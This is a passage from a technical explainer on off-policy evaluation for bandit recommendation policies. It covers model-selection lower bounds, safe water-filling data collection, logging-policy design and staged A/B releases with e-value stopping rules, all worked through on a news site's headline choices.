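The first term, the approximation error, measures how badly the class fits the true rewards. The number of features, dₖ, measures the class's complexity. The coverage term Cₖ(π) is large if π takes actions whose features are rare in the log. An oracle would know which class makes the whole expression smallest.

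By the theorem, no selection rule can always come close to the oracle's bound. There is a nested collection of classes such that, for any factor α and some log size n of order α², every selection algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least α times that bound on at least one bandit problem.

The proof uses two actions and no contexts. Suppose the log contains a million rounds with action 1, which has an average reward of −0.05, and 100 rounds with action 2, which has an average reward of either 0 or −0.10. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the observed average for action 2 has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the difference between the two possibilities. Any algorithm therefore has an expected shortfall of at least 0.0125 in one of the two cases.

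The oracle chooses between two classes. The smaller one estimates action 1 and always predicts 0 for action 2, which is exactly right in the first case. The larger one estimates both actions and suits the second case, where the best action is the one with a million rounds. In either case the oracle's bound is at most 0.0014. The shortfall that no algorithm can avoid is about nine times larger, and this ratio grows without limit as the log becomes more unbalanced.

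The oracle does so well because knowing the right class amounts to knowing whether action 2 is good. The theorem implies that a better search method cannot always make up for missing data, but it doesn't rule out safe improvement, since an engineer can still test a candidate against π0.

Lee and colleagues also give a method for each case where the engineer can ignore one of the three errors. If every class fits the true rewards, choosing the action with the highest penalised prediction across all classes nearly matches the oracle. If the log covers every action well, ordinary validation of the reward predictions works, though its guarantee weakens as the largest possible weight grows. If complexity doesn't matter, the engineer can use the largest class.

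### Collecting a better log

If the log has too few rounds with an action, the logging policy should take that action more often, without losing too many clicks. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) requires the new logging policy to earn at least a fraction α of the production policy's reward, whatever the true rewards are. Within this limit, the method makes the smallest action probability as large as possible.

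If nothing is known about the rewards, every action must keep at least α times its current probability, because it might be the only one with any reward. The remaining 1 − α of the probability can be reassigned. Their method gives it to the least likely action until that action is as likely as the next, then raises both together, and so on. They call this water-filling and prove that no other safe policy has a higher minimum probability. The table shows their example with α = 0.8, alongside a simple mixture that follows the production policy 80 per cent of the time.

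| Logging policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 80% production, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6.8 |
| 55% production, 45% uniform | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 4.9 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.8 |

Knowing something about the rewards allows much more exploration under the same loss limit. With a 2 per cent limit and no other information, π0 can show headline B on about 3 per cent of the news site's desktop visits, up from 1 per cent. If earlier data show that B's click rate is at least 0.045 and A's is at most 0.055, B's share can rise to 11 per cent. The candidate that shows A on phones and B on desktops would then need about 110,000 rounds, instead of about a million, for an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

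Zhu and Kveton want to learn about every action, but a site that already knows which policy it wants to evaluate can collect data more efficiently. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that the best logging probabilities for estimating a policy's value with IPS are proportional to π(a|x) √μ(x, a), where μ is the click probability. If neither the policy nor the rewards are known, choosing actions uniformly is best in the worst case. With several possible target policies, the design uses the average of their squared probabilities.

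The difference can be large when there are many actions. In one of their simulations, the target policy chose among the 10 best of 10,000 items. Logging 1,000 rounds from the 10 items with the highest estimated rewards was as informative as 100,000 rounds of uniform logging. But this design never shows the other 9,990 items, so the log lacks support if the target policy uses any of them.

For a safety test, the site needs to estimate the candidate's improvement over π0 rather than its value. The same calculation then gives logging probabilities proportional to |π(a|x) − π0(a|x)| √μ(x, a). On desktops, where the candidate always shows B and π0 nearly always shows A, the site would show each headline about half the time. This would produce the most informative log, but collecting it might exceed the loss limit.

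### Releasing the candidate to a few readers first

A small randomised release is an A/B test in which the candidate serves each visit with probability ρ and π0 serves the rest. It needs no importance weights, so recording errors, hidden confounding and missing support in the old log cannot distort the result. Both policies also serve the same readers on the same days.

The site needs a rule for stopping early if the candidate does harm. Let zₜ be rₜ/ρ if the candidate served visit t and −rₜ/(1 − ρ) if π0 did. The average of zₜ is the candidate's true improvement. For a fixed λ below ρ, the product

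(1 − λz₁) × … × (1 − λzₜ)

is a running e-value against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least as good as π0. The site withdraws the candidate when the product reaches 20. If the candidate is never worse than π0, this happens with a probability of at most 5 per cent, however often the site checks.

The table shows how this would work if the news site chose the best λ. The example is one of the site's far candidates, which loses 0.005 clicks per visit.

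| Share of visits served by the candidate | Visits until the site typically stops | Visits served by the candidate | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 228,000 | 11,400 | 57 |
| 20% | 69,000 | 13,800 | 69 |
| 50% | 46,000 | 22,800 | 114 |

Raising the share from 5 to 20 per cent makes the release more than three times as fast and loses only 12 more clicks. Starting at 5 per cent may still be sensible, because the candidate could be much worse than expected or have a fault that shows up within hours. The site can raise the share later without restarting the product, as long as it sets the share for each visit in advance and keeps λ below it.

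A second product, with plus signs instead of minus signs, measures the evidence for an improvement, but it grows slowly when the gain is small. With a 20 per cent release, the near candidate would typically need about 218,000 visits, compared with about 9,300 logged rounds for the paired e-value, because the direct comparison does not use the fact that the two policies usually make the same choice. Applying importance weights to the release data can recover the lost efficiency, but the result then depends on correct propensities again. A reasonable compromise is to use the direct comparison to detect harm and the weighted one to confirm a gain.

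The site should withdraw a harmful candidate at once but wait at least a full week before expanding a promising one, so that any novelty effect can fade. If each reader must always get the same policy, the site should update the products once per reader rather than once per visit, because later visits by the same reader are no longer randomised.
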